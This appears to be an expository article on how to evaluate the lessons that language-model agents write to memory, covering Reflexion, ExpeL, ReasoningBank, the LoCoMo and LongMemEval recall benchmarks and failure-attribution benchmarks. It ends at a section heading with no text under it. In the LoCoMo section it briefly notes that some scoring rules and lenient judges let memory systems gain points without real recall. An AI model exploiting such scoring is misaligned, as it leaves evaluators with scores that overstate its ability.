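# Measuring the validity of lessons stored by language-model agents

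## What a stored lesson is and what it claims

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. At each step, the model issues an action, such as a search, a click or a shell command, and reads the response before choosing the next action. One attempt at a task is an episode, and the step-by-step record of its actions and responses is a trajectory. The model's parameters usually stay fixed between episodes, so an agent that works out why a build fails will have to work it out again next time unless something outside the model saves the finding for later episodes.

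Many agents therefore write themselves lessons. A lesson is a text that the agent writes from one or more episodes to guide later ones; research papers also call it a reflection, an insight, a rule or an update. The agent saves it in a memory store, the files or database that persist between episodes, and loads it into the model's input when a later task begins. People can read and correct these texts more easily than a model's parameters. But a lesson can be wrong in any way a written statement can, and an agent can still retrieve it perfectly and act on it.

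### The loop of acting, writing and reading

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, puts the process into two equations:

*a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, R(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ), *g*ₜ)

*M*ₜ₊₁ = U(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

The upper line describes how the agent uses its memory. At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*, a reading function R picks out the relevant part of the memory store *M*, and the model π chooses an action *a* based on the input, the retrieved memory and its current goals *g*. The lower line describes how the agent writes to memory. An updating function U takes the old store, the input, the action, the environment's response *o* and any score *r*, and produces the new store. Agents that write lessons usually do so once per episode, not at every step. Because stored lessons affect the agent's later actions, and those actions affect what it stores next, a single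 bad entry can spoil many later decisions.

The historical starting point is the design in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). An actor attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the trajectory by comparing the answer with a known one, running tests or applying a rule of thumb. After a failure, a self-reflection model reads the trajectory and score and writes a paragraph about what went wrong and what to do instead. The store holds only the last one to three of these paragraphs, which the actor reads before trying the same task again. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over repeated attempts, about 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without reflections. But on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because they saw no improvement.

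Reflexion's lessons serve one task. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extracts lessons meant to carry over to other tasks. The agent first practises on training tasks, retrying each failed one in the manner of Reflexion. A model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task and looks for common patterns in batches of successes from different tasks. From these it edits one shared list of rules, using the operations ADD, EDIT, UPVOTE and DOWNVOTE. A new rule starts with a count of two. An upvote or an edit raises the count, a downvote lowers it, and the rule is removed when the count reaches zero. Before each test task, the agent reads the whole list and the most similar successful trajectories from practice. One rule for ALFWorld is that a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a cabinet or drawer. The votes come from a model reading further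 trajectories, so the count measures how often that model agreed with a rule, not how often the rule worked when the agent followed it.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later form with no separate practice stage. After each task in a sequence, the agent writes up to three items, from failures as well as successes. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a body of advice or reasoning. For a new task, the system finds the stored task with the most similar wording and adds its items to the agent's instructions. The agent never sees the correct outcome. Instead, a language model judges whether the episode succeeded, and the agent accordingly records a strategy to repeat or a mistake to avoid. The judge was right 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks where Ouyang and colleagues checked it. The system adds new items to the store without merging or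 pruning them.

By mid-2026 commercial agents did much the same. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the coding agent Claude Code's automatic memory, which is on by default. The model selects what to keep, such as build commands and debugging insights, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes load at the start of every session. Users write standing instructions in a separate file. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar function that users must switch on. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it works in the background and turns earlier threads into local files of preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls, with supporting evidence from those threads. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that searches past sessions and memory stores for recurring mistakes and reorganises the stored text,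 with or without human review. Dreaming is a form of consolidation, the rewriting of several episodes or older lessons into a new, more general lesson.

### Lessons and records

A memory store can also hold plain records, which are much easier to check than lessons. In Du's example, a user corrected the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. A note of those corrections is a record, and anyone with the logs can confirm it. "The user prefers DD/MM/YYYY" is a lesson because it goes beyond the three events. It could be false even though all three happened, for instance if the corrections applied only to one client's documents.

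*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts memory designs by how far they move from the record. Storage keeps a one-to-one match between entries and what happened. Reflection turns a single trajectory into a critique or correction, which is stored as its own entry. Experience, in the paper's sense, condenses many similar trajectories into rules. The further a design moves from the record, the harder it is to trace a sentence back to its source. ExpeL's instructions even tell the model not to mention the trials in its rules, because the rules should apply generally. ReasoningBank keeps the original trajectory next to the items, so a reader can still compare the two.

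### The four claims, and a false lesson that works

A lesson contains up to four claims: what happened, why it happened, what to do next time, and in which situations to do it. The explanation of why an attempt failed or succeeded is called the diagnosis, and the situations the lesson is meant to apply to are its scope. Some lessons omit claims, such as ExpeL's rule to double-check the final answer before concluding, which leaves out what happened and why, and whose scope is every task.

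In a constructed example, an agent has to export a large customer file from a web service. The export fails with a general error message. The agent splits the file in two and tries again, and both halves go through. It stores the lesson "Large files fail, so split them first." But the first attempt failed because the agent's login had expired. A background process renewed the login before the second attempt, so the whole file would have gone through then too.

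| Claim | In the export lesson | True or false | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A large file failed to export | True | The trajectory |
| Why it happened | The file was too large | False: the login had expired | Exporting the whole file with a valid login |
| What to do next time | Split the file first | False as a remedy: splitting does not renew a login | Exporting a split file with an expired login |
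| In which situations | Whenever a file is large | False: large files go through with a valid login, and small ones fail without it | Exporting large and small files, each with a valid and an expired login |

The trajectory is enough to check only the claim about what happened; checking the others requires new trials. The agent had some grounds for its conclusion, since the outcome changed when it changed one thing, but something else that it couldn't see had changed at the same time. As long as the login stays valid, every split export will succeed and seem to confirm the lesson.

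Shinn and colleagues print a real lesson with a similar mixture. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent found the mug and a lamp on desk 1, but it took the mug to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to switch one on. In its reflection, the agent blamed the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there. On the next attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded. The observation was true and the plan to go to desk 1 was useful. Shinn and colleagues also accept the diagnosis, but it is doubtful because the agent again took the mug before turning to the lamp in the successful attempt. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) argue that Reflexion assumes agents diagnose their own failures correctly, and they found many false diagnoses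 in its logs.

Even a lesson's claim about what happened can be false. In Reflexion's programming experiments, the agent writes its own tests, and a bad test can reject a correct program, so the agent reflects on a failure that didn't happen. Among Python programs that failed the agent's tests, 40% were correct on the HumanEval benchmark and 59% on MBPP.

### Properties to test one by one

These examples call for separate tests of separate properties:

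- Recall is bringing back stored information when a question or task calls for it, which is mainly what LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two benchmarks built on long conversations, measure.
- Faithfulness is agreement between a lesson and the recorded trajectory it came from.
- A correct diagnosis names the actual cause of the failure or success.
- Transfer is the effect of a lesson on tasks other than the one it came from.
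- Harm is a drop in performance or safety that results from reading a lesson.
- Calibration is the match between the confidence attached to lessons and how often they prove right.
- Durability is how well a lesson stays valid while agents rewrite it and the world changes.

A lesson can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The agent in the export example may recall its lesson word for word, and the trajectory does contain the reported failure, but the diagnosis is wrong. The same advice would transfer to another service with a real size limit and help there. It would do harm if the recipient needed the file in one piece, or if the login expired again and the agent kept cutting the file smaller instead of logging in. The wording, "large files fail", is far too confident for a lesson based on one failure. On durability, Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge can remain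 close in meaning to the task at hand, so a search by similarity may keep returning it after it has become false.

### What one success score leaves out

Researchers and vendors mostly report how often the whole agent succeeds. In the better cases, the score comes from a verifier, a program or rule that checks the outcome without relying on the agent's own account. To credit memory with any of the success, an evaluator also needs a no-memory baseline, which is the same agent run on the same tasks with its memory store empty. On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, Ouyang and colleagues report 40.5% success without memory and 48.8% with ReasoningBank, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the export example, an agent with an empty store and a valid login would send the whole file and succeed, which would show that the lesson added nothing. Dixit and colleagues found two household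 tasks that the agent solved on its first attempt with its memory wiped, though it had needed seven and eight trials with its reflections in place.

Comparison with the baseline measures only the net effect of everything in the store. A gain of 8.3 points can come from a store in which some lessons helped, some did nothing and some made the agent fail tasks. Results on the shopping tasks suggest such a mixture. Success rose from 39.0% without memory to 49.7% when the agent read the items from one past episode, then fell to 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4% with items from two, three and four episodes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect conflicts or noise among the items, but the scores do not show which items are responsible.

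ExpeL is further complicated because its agent reads rules and records together. On ALFWorld, the agent succeeded in 59% of tasks with both, 50% with the rules alone, 55% with the past trajectories alone and 40% with neither. Even the 50% measures the effect of the whole list of rules rather than individual rules. When Zhao and colleagues added the agent's reflections to the material the model used to write its rules, success on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA fell from 39% to 29%, close to the 28% of the agent without memory. They suggest that some reflections contained invented details, which is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing the reflections with the trajectories.

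A score can also be insensitive to errors in the store. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy and found that agents had similar success rates when judge accuracy was between 70% and 90%. They take this as a sign of robustness, which it is if the aim is to raise success. But it also means that three in ten episodes can be stored under the wrong label, with a failure recorded as a success or the reverse, and have little effect on the success rate. The agent may have drawn usable advice from the mislabelled episodes anyway, or small gains elsewhere may have offset the harm they did.

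Customer figures are even coarser. Anthropic reports that completion rates at Harvey, a legal AI company, rose about sixfold in tests with dreaming, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* credits memory with a 97% cut in first-pass errors at the retailer Rakuten. These numbers may well reflect good lessons, but they could just as easily come from a store that also contained the export lesson. To find that lesson, someone would have to compare the entry with its trajectory, repeat the export with the login held valid, and then rerun later tasks with only that entry removed.

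## What memory recall benchmarks measure

An agent must be able to find a stored lesson to use it. Researchers test this ability with recall benchmarks. They give a memory system a long history, ask questions about it and compare the responses with an answer key. The two standard benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, use chat histories, so the system mostly has to recall personal facts or events, and rarely anything like a lesson.

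### LoCoMo

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between pairs of simulated people. According to Snap Research's project page of the same name, two language models each receive a persona and a timeline of causally connected life events. They chat across many sessions, share pictures, and look up their own memories of earlier sessions as they write. Human annotators then filter and correct the conversations so that they stay consistent throughout.

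The questions come in five types. Single-hop questions draw on one place in the conversation, and multi-hop questions combine several. Temporal questions concern dates and order, and a fourth type requires common sense or world knowledge as well as the conversation. Adversarial questions are designed to mislead, and the right response is to recognise that the conversation does not contain the answer. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) reprints one of the questions, "What do Jon and Gina both have in common?", for which the reference answer is "They lost their jobs and decided to start their own businesses."

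The original scores are F1 scores, which measure word overlap as twice the number of words shared by the answer and the key, divided by their combined word count. On a plain word count, the correct answer "Both lost their jobs and started businesses" shares five words with the key and scores 10/18, or 0.56, while the wrong answer "They kept their jobs and decided to start their own businesses" scores 20/22, or 0.91. Most later evaluators therefore use a language model to judge the answers.

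Sources disagree about LoCoMo's size because it exists in two versions. The February 2024 preprint by Maharana and colleagues reports conversations averaging 300 turns over up to 35 sessions, and the August 2024 conference paper reports 600 turns over up to 32 sessions. The figure of 50 conversations belongs to the preprint's description, and *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) still repeats both the figure and the description. The public files hold 10 conversations, a subset the developers selected to keep evaluation costs low, according to SourcePulse's *locomo by snap-research*, a summary of the code repository. Recent scores nearly always refer to these 10.

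The 10 conversations come with 1,986 questions. Many papers, including *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), drop the 446 adversarial questions and report on the remaining 1,540, but their reasons differ. *Mem0* (2025), which describes a widely used memory system, cites a lack of reference answers. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) objects to the scoring rule, which awards a point whenever a system replies that no information is available, so a system can gain points by discarding content. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) keeps the category and argues against excluding questions merely because a system does badly on them. It also disputes that the questions are unanswerable, because it found ordinary statements, such as "self-care is important", listed as their reference answers. Those statements may be the wrong answers that the questions are designed to elicit,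 in which case a system that matches them has failed the question.

The usual score leaves out more than a fifth of the benchmark, the part that tests whether a system reports that it has no evidence. Comparing the remaining categories across papers also needs care because their names vary. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement* calls the largest group, 841 questions, "open-domain", while *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) calls it "single-hop".

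### LongMemEval

LoCoMo uses chats between two people, whereas *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) tests what an assistant remembers about its user. A model wrote background paragraphs about 164 user attributes, such as belongings and life events, and proposed questions with answers. Human experts then filtered and rewrote all the questions, ending with 500, and broke each answer into short statements of evidence.

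Next, two models played user and assistant, and the one playing the user was instructed to reveal each piece of evidence only in passing. For instance, a user mentions having just bought a car while asking for help with car insurance. The experts edited these chats, added dates and scattered them among unrelated ones. The standard version, LongMemEval-S, has about 115,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of history per question. A longer version has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

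Six of the seven question types cover facts from the user, facts from the assistant, preferences, information spread over several sessions, facts that have changed, and time. For the seventh, Wu and colleagues rewrote 30 questions to contain a false premise, so the system should decline to answer them.

Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, follows one question through a memory system: "How many different doctors did I visit?" The history has 45 sessions and about 78,000 words. The answer is three: a primary care physician, an ear, nose and throat specialist, and a dermatologist. To answer correctly, a system has to find three relevant sessions, recognize that two mentions of Dr. Patel refer to the same person, and leave out a colonoscopy that the user was only considering. A simpler system read ten sessions, found none of the three, and replied that the history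 recorded no doctor's visits.

GPT-4o, a language model, compares each answer with the key, and Wu and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. Because annotators marked where the evidence is, an evaluator can also score retrieval separately, by measuring how much of the evidence appears among the first few items a system finds, which helps to distinguish failed searches from misreadings. Even when given only the relevant sessions, GPT-4o scored up to 10 percentage points lower with a poor reading strategy than with the best one, which combined a structured text format with an instruction to take notes before answering.

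In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 97 of the questions, using histories about a tenth as long as those in LongMemEval-S. ChatGPT running GPT-4o answered 58% correctly, compared with 92% when the same model could read the whole history. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chats went on. Coze, another commercial assistant, often failed to record facts that the user had mentioned indirectly. Both problems arose when the systems wrote to memory, so better search could not have fixed them.

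### Scores in 2026 and errors in the keys

Two years later, the best systems scored close to the maximum on LongMemEval-S. In March 2026 the consulting firm PwC reported 478 correct answers out of 500 for its system Chronos. Chanhnourack reached 479 and 475 in two runs of one system. These differences are too small to rank the systems. When the same judge rescored the answers from the 479 run, the total was 478. Chanhnourack had also developed the system on the same 500 questions. A public claim of 481 came from an easier version of the benchmark that contains only the sessions with the evidence.

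Much of the score depends on the model that reads the retrieved text. Chanhnourack's results ranged from 93 to 479 when different models read the same retrieved text. The models also differed in their tools and other settings, so model quality alone doesn't explain the spread, but the spread is far larger than any gap between leading memory systems.

LoCoMo has no comparable list of best scores, because teams use different models, prompts and ways of loading the conversations. The available results suggest caution about what they measure, because the conversations are short enough for a model to do without a memory store. *AMA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini scored 0.717 when it read the whole conversation, 0.580 with the memory system Zep and 0.415 with another, MemGPT.

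The answer keys contain errors. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026), the most detailed audit, found wrong answers for 99 of the 1,540 questions, or 6.4%, so a system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6%. One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption only a red sports car. The model name comes from the search term for the stock photo, which memory systems are not given. Another answer puts "last Saturday" on a Sunday, and 24 attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

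A separate check found a roughly similar error rate. For *LazyMem* (2026), three annotators went back to the conversations and found 19 faulty answer keys among 314 LoCoMo questions, about 6%. LongMemEval has had less scrutiny. Chanhnourack lists eight questionable keys, one clearly defective and seven borderline, but checked only questions that one of the tested models had got wrong.

Judges can also be too lenient. Penfieldlabs wrote a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic for each of the 1,540 questions, and a commonly used judge accepted 62.81% of them. It rejected about 89% of answers with wrong names or dates but accepted most vague ones. Some judges are lenient by instruction. *EnSIMem* (2026) instructs its judge to be generous and to accept a longer answer that touches the same topic as the answer key. A system can score well under such a rule by finding the right conversation,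 even if it extracts nothing specific from it.

### How a false lesson earns full marks

Even if every answer key were correct and every judge strict, the scores would not show whether a lesson is true. A key records what someone said or stored, which is appropriate for personal facts because the user is the authority on them. If a user mentions three doctors, an assistant has no reason to check with the clinics. But storing a lesson about why an export failed does not make the explanation correct.

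The agent in the export example blamed the file's size for a failure that an expired login had caused. An evaluator could turn its history into a recall test in the style of LongMemEval:

| Kind of question | Question | Answer in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | What happened when you first exported the customer file? | It failed with a general error message |
| Assistant's statement | What did you conclude about large files? | They fail, so split them first |
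| Several sessions | How many split exports have failed since then? | None |
| Changed fact | What is your current advice for large files? | Split them first, as no later note replaces this |
| False premise | Which size limit did the error message give? | It did not mention one |

The agent can answer all five questions correctly and still split files unnecessarily. The last answer suggests that the diagnosis has little support, but the agent gets no credit for drawing that conclusion. If the evaluator added the question "Why did the first export fail?" and took the answer key from the agent's notes, the expected answer would be that the file was too large. An agent that had correctly traced the failure to the login would be marked wrong.

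A question about changed facts would show that the lesson is false only if the history contained a correction, such as a later session that mentioned the expired login. A good system should then prefer that explanation. Without such a session, the false lesson remains the latest entry, so the benchmark would count it as the correct answer.

One remedy is to decide the facts before writing the history. *Ground Truth First* (2026) recommends this order for memory benchmarks and criticises LoCoMo for generating conversations first and extracting the answer key from them afterwards. In the export example, the evaluator would first set the login to expire, then let the agent fail and write its lesson, and then compare the lesson with the known cause. The answer key would then contain what happened, even if no one in the history had noticed it.

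Stores of records also tend to score higher on recall than stores of lessons. Wu and colleagues found that replacing the original chats with summaries or extracted facts usually lowered accuracy on LongMemEval, because details were lost. Extracted facts helped only with questions that combine several sessions. Lessons omit details by design, so a store of good lessons may score lower on such a test than a store of raw logs and still be more useful to an agent at work.

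### What recall tests are good for

Recall tests nonetheless have practical strengths. Anyone can check an answer key by searching the history for the sentence that supports it, which is how the auditors found the Ferrari. Building LongMemEval took about 400 hours of human work, but any later team can reuse its questions. Testing the export lesson itself, by contrast, would require a working service and a new round of exports.

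Recall benchmarks also detect a real memory failure, in which the system doesn't retrieve the evidence needed to answer. In the question about doctors, the simpler system never retrieved the relevant sessions, so no model reading its selection could have answered correctly. Chanhnourack ran the same model once with up to ten sessions per question and once with up to sixteen sessions plus an index of evidence. Correct answers rose from 454 to 474. In the second run, the model correctly answered 23 questions it had previously missed and missed three it had previously answered correctly. For 18 of those 23, the smaller selection had lacked some of the marked evidence. This is consistent with better retrieval having helped, although the second run also added the index and changed the instructions.

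Lessons, too, must be recalled before they can help. An agent with a true and useful lesson about logins will repeat its mistake if its search returns notes about file sizes instead. How hard recall is depends on the agent's design. ExpeL's agent reads its whole list of rules before every test task, so finding a rule is trivial, but an agent that searches thousands of notes may miss the one it needs.

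Recalling a lesson does not make it true or useful. The lesson may be false, may not apply to the task, or may add nothing to what the agent would have done anyway. On Continual-ARC, agents retrieved lessons that did not help them, and MemTrapBench is relevant to whether a useful lesson has to be true. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) criticizes benchmarks such as LoCoMo for not evaluating whether retained knowledge improves later work. A poor recall score is a reason to expect that stored lessons will go unused, but a good score does not establish that they are true or useful.

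### Tests that ask for more than recall

Several newer benchmarks measure more of what a lesson has to do. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) adds questions in which the user never asks for the stored fact. Penfieldlabs gives the example of a user who mentions adopting a rescue dog and, in a later session, asks what kind of pet food to buy. The system has to connect the two unprompted, which is much closer to how an agent uses a lesson. Performance on such cases collapsed as conversations grew longer, while recall of simple, localised facts held up. The new questions test whether a stored fact affects a later reply, but not whether the fact was true. The benchmark also still includes the 1,540 original questions with their faulty answer keys.

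MemoryAgentBench (Hu et al., 2025) feeds long material to a system piece by piece, as if over many turns. Its test-time learning tasks supply labelled examples, such as customer queries sorted into categories, and then ask the system to label new queries. This goes beyond recall because the correct label for a new query is not stored. But the benchmark provides correct labels for its examples, whereas an agent that writes lessons has to work out for itself what went wrong. Correct answers also do not show whether the system formed a sound rule or copied the label of a similar example.

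The same benchmark tests selective forgetting with lists in which later facts contradict earlier ones, and the system has to answer from the later fact. Agents need this ability because an old lesson can become obsolete when a service changes. However, the later facts are deliberately altered versions of true ones, so the answer that earns the point is often false outside the test. The test therefore measures whether a system follows the latest entry, without checking whether that entry is correct. If the agent in the export example had first noted "Renew the login" and later replaced it with "Split large files", this scoring would reward it for forgetting the true lesson.

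HaluMem, also from 2025, separately tests how a memory system extracts memories, updates them and uses them to answer questions. It pairs conversations between users and assistants with a list of the memories the system should save and the changes it should make to them. If an answer is wrong, evaluators can see whether the system never saved the fact, made one up, missed an update or misused a correct entry. HaluMem found that errors arose during extraction and updating and then carried over into the answers.

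Checking whether entries are faithful to the conversation when they are written could catch part of the problem with the export lesson. If the reference list contained only the failed export and the two successful halves, "Large files fail" would count as an unsupported addition. But if a user had told the assistant that large files fail, an entry repeating this would match the reference list and count as correct. HaluMem measures whether the store agrees with the conversation, so it cannot detect an error that the conversation already contains.

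*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing lessons. It replaces chats with the trajectories of web agents that worked on shopping sites, a forum and ServiceNow, a platform for office work. About half of the attempts succeeded. Human experts read the trajectories and wrote 451 questions about what an experienced colleague would have learned from them. The questions cover page layouts, the effects of actions, workflows, recurring problems ("gotchas"), and assumptions that hold elsewhere but not on these sites. Each gotcha question is written as a message from an inexperienced worker, with a screenshot. Many questions can be answered only from failed attempts.

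A memory system takes in the trajectories one by one, 100 in the small version and about 500 in the larger one. It then receives a question and returns the material it selects as relevant. The same model answers from that material for every memory system, so no system gains from having a better answering model. The experts kept only questions that at least two of four leading models had answered wrongly without the history. In a later check, the best model without the history answered 14.1% correctly.

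The best memory system in the paper, AgentRunbook-C, scored 72.5%. It keeps the raw trajectories as files and has a coding agent search them when a question arrives. AgentRunbook-R, which prepares separate collections of observations, events and strategy notes in advance, scored 57.8% and answered several times faster. The comparison suggests that searching the raw trajectories helps with specific questions about past work. It does not show that strategy notes are useless, because the two systems also search differently.

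A further experiment with LongMemEval-V2 shows that perfect recall does not guarantee correct answers. Wu and colleagues gave a coding agent exactly the trajectories that contained the answers. It correctly answered 98.6% of the questions about page layouts and other static details, 81.5% of those about workflows, and only 51.7% of those about gotchas, which are the questions most like lessons about failure. In another version, a smaller setup built on GPT-5.4-mini received short excerpts containing the evidence, along with written strategy notes, instead of whole trajectories. Its accuracy rose from 69.7% to 90.5% on workflows but fell from 48.4% to 46.7% on gotchas. The same change raised the accuracy of another model, Qwen3.5-9B, on gotchas from 31.0% to 48.4%.

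LongMemEval-V2 adds questions about procedures and failures, drawn from real agent work, and can detect when an agent applies a rule to a site where it does not hold. It does not have the agent carry out the workflow, so it cannot measure whether the knowledge improves performance. It also does not test individual lessons in the store, because a system can answer well from raw records while also holding false notes. The answer key still depends on what experts could infer from the trajectories. They can compare hundreds of attempts, so they are more likely than the agent was to notice that some large files go through intact. But if the login had happened to expire in every attempt with a large file, an expert could mistakenly write "large files fail" into the key.

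## Whether a lesson correctly explains what went wrong

When an agent retrieves a lesson, it usually acts on the cause the lesson gives. That cause can be wrong even if the lesson is faithful to its trajectory, because naming a cause implies what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and the trajectory records only what did happen.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) describes a failed travel plan that shows how a faithful lesson can give the wrong cause. One agent read nightly lodging prices as totals for a two-night stay. A later step corrected an arithmetic error in the budget for food and activities, but the lodging total stayed wrong through repeated checks. If an agent had then stored the lesson "Check the arithmetic in the food budget," the trajectory would confirm that this error occurred, but the error had already been fixed and the plan failed because of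 the lodging price.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause of a failure by what would have prevented it. Take a failed trajectory τ, replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, keep the earlier steps and let the later ones follow from the change. Call the new trajectory τ⁽ᵗ⁾, and let Z be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Step *t* is a decisive error if

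Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause.

This test shows that the expired login caused the failed export, but only if the rerun also starts with an expired login. If the rerun starts with a valid login, splitting the file will seem to work again. The definition is therefore less reliable when the rerun differs from the original conditions.

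### Finding the step that caused the failure

Reruns are expensive, so most tests compare a model's answer with a human judgement. For the Who&When dataset, three experts read 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents and named the decisive step in each. The work took them about 84 hours, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. When Zhang and colleagues tested language models on the same task in 2025, the best method named the same step as the experts in 14.2% of the logs.

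Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for two versions of GPT-5.6 and for Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The models named the right step in about half of the short logs and a third of the long ones. The scores on the long logs are all multiples of 1/28, so there were probably 28 long logs, which would put the best model only four logs ahead of the worst.

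LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps, and half of them continued for at least 48 steps after the error that caused the failure. The method that worked best with GPT-5.6 Sol first retrieves suspicious steps, then checks whether each error was new or already present in the instructions the agent had received.

| Logs | Average length | Who named the step | Exact step |
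|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 9 steps | Five models from 2026 | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long | 29 steps | The same five models | 25–39% |
| LongRCA Bench, 200 runs | About 150 steps | GPT-5.6 Sol, one prompt | 17% |
| LongRCA Bench, 200 runs | About 150 steps | GPT-5.6 Sol, best method | 30% |
| LongRCA Bench, runs with several annotators | Not given | Pairs of human annotators | 40% agreement |

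The last row shows how uncertain the labels are. Two people who read the same run named the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements, but a model's answer may still be defensible if it differs from the final label.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had similar doubts in *DoVer*. They reviewed 29 of the Who&When logs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. Some runs contained several attempts, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. In seven runs, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels they considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones.

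Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed runs from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. They checked whether the correct actions could still reach the goal after each change the agent had made to the database. Only 66 runs (11.1%) had a decisive step, meaning an action that put the goal out of reach. In the rest, the agent stopped or passed the customer to a human when it could still have finished the task. A lesson that blames one action misdescribes such a run, because the agent failed by giving up. The share of failures with a decisive step ranges from 0% to 87.4% across agents and benchmarks.

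Benchmark labels often mark the step where the agent gives up as the decisive one, which makes high scores easy to get. On three sets of τ-bench runs, Naagarajan and Streif scored 67% to 96% by always choosing the last step, without reading the run. On Who&When, the best rules of this kind score only 12% to 16%, so the newer models' results there reflect more than the position of the labels.

A model's internal activations may also contain more information about a failure than its written answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open models. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the classifier identified the step with the error in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were correct in at most 14.3%. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled examples and could learn where annotators tend to place the error.

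### BenchTrace and its three questions

A lesson can identify the step where an agent went wrong but misexplain the error. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests both identification and explanation, along with whether a correct answer helps an agent later. Its 1,821 recorded episodes come from six tasks: text adventures (Jericho), household chores (ALFWorld), navigation on a grid (BabyAI), science experiments (ScienceWorld), web shopping and group travel planning. The researchers ran several models with several memory designs, and people helped when an agent stopped improving, so the dataset includes failures that a single agent would not reach on its own.

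Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, annotated every episode. They marked the failures that most harmed the outcome and gave each a range of steps, a type and a one-sentence cause. One type, "feedback blindness", covers an agent that repeats an action after the environment has rejected it. A human expert settled the annotators' disagreements over these failures.

The model under test then reads an episode and answers three kinds of question:

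- Detection: does the agent's performance have room for improvement?
- Localization: which ranges of steps, up to three, did most to hold the agent back?
- Diagnosis: given the correct range, what type of failure was it, and what went wrong?

| Question | Measure | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Correct answers | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Localization | Overlap with the annotated range, 0 to 1 | 0.460 | 0.569 |
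| Diagnosis: type | Correct answers | 45.1% | 55.8% |
| Diagnosis: cause | Judge's score, 0 to 1 | 0.597 | 0.754 |

Detection is almost trivial, because the prompt includes the agent's score and the maximum score, and every stored episode contains at least one annotated failure. A model that always answered "yes" would apparently be right every time. The overlap in the second row is the number of steps in both ranges divided by the number in either range. The diagnosis scores are inflated in one respect, because the model receives the correct location, which an agent writing its own lessons has to find first.

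Huang and colleagues therefore also counted how many episodes each model passed on all three questions in sequence, where passing localization required an overlap of at least 0.6. Both models passed fewer than 30%, and the most common reason for failure was a wrong diagnosis. Group travel planning, where the episodes contain subtle mistakes in mostly good plans, was especially hard. The judge gave GPT-4.1's explanations there an average score of only 0.289. Both models date from 2025, and the gains on Who&When since then suggest that current models would pass more episodes, but how many more is unknown.

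The two annotating models sometimes disagreed, which makes these scores less certain. For failures that both had marked as important, Huang and colleagues found that agreement on location ranged from 0.506 in ScienceWorld to 0.732 in ALFWorld, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on the type of failure, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.230 in BabyAI to 0.641 in web shopping. The human expert resolved conflicts but may not have caught errors that both models made. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged the tested models' explanations, so any bias in how it explains failures may affect both the reference diagnoses and the scores. Nobody reran the episodes to confirm a cause, so a "correct" diagnosis in BenchTrace is one that matches an informed reading of the trajectory.

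### Whether a correct diagnosis prevents the next failure

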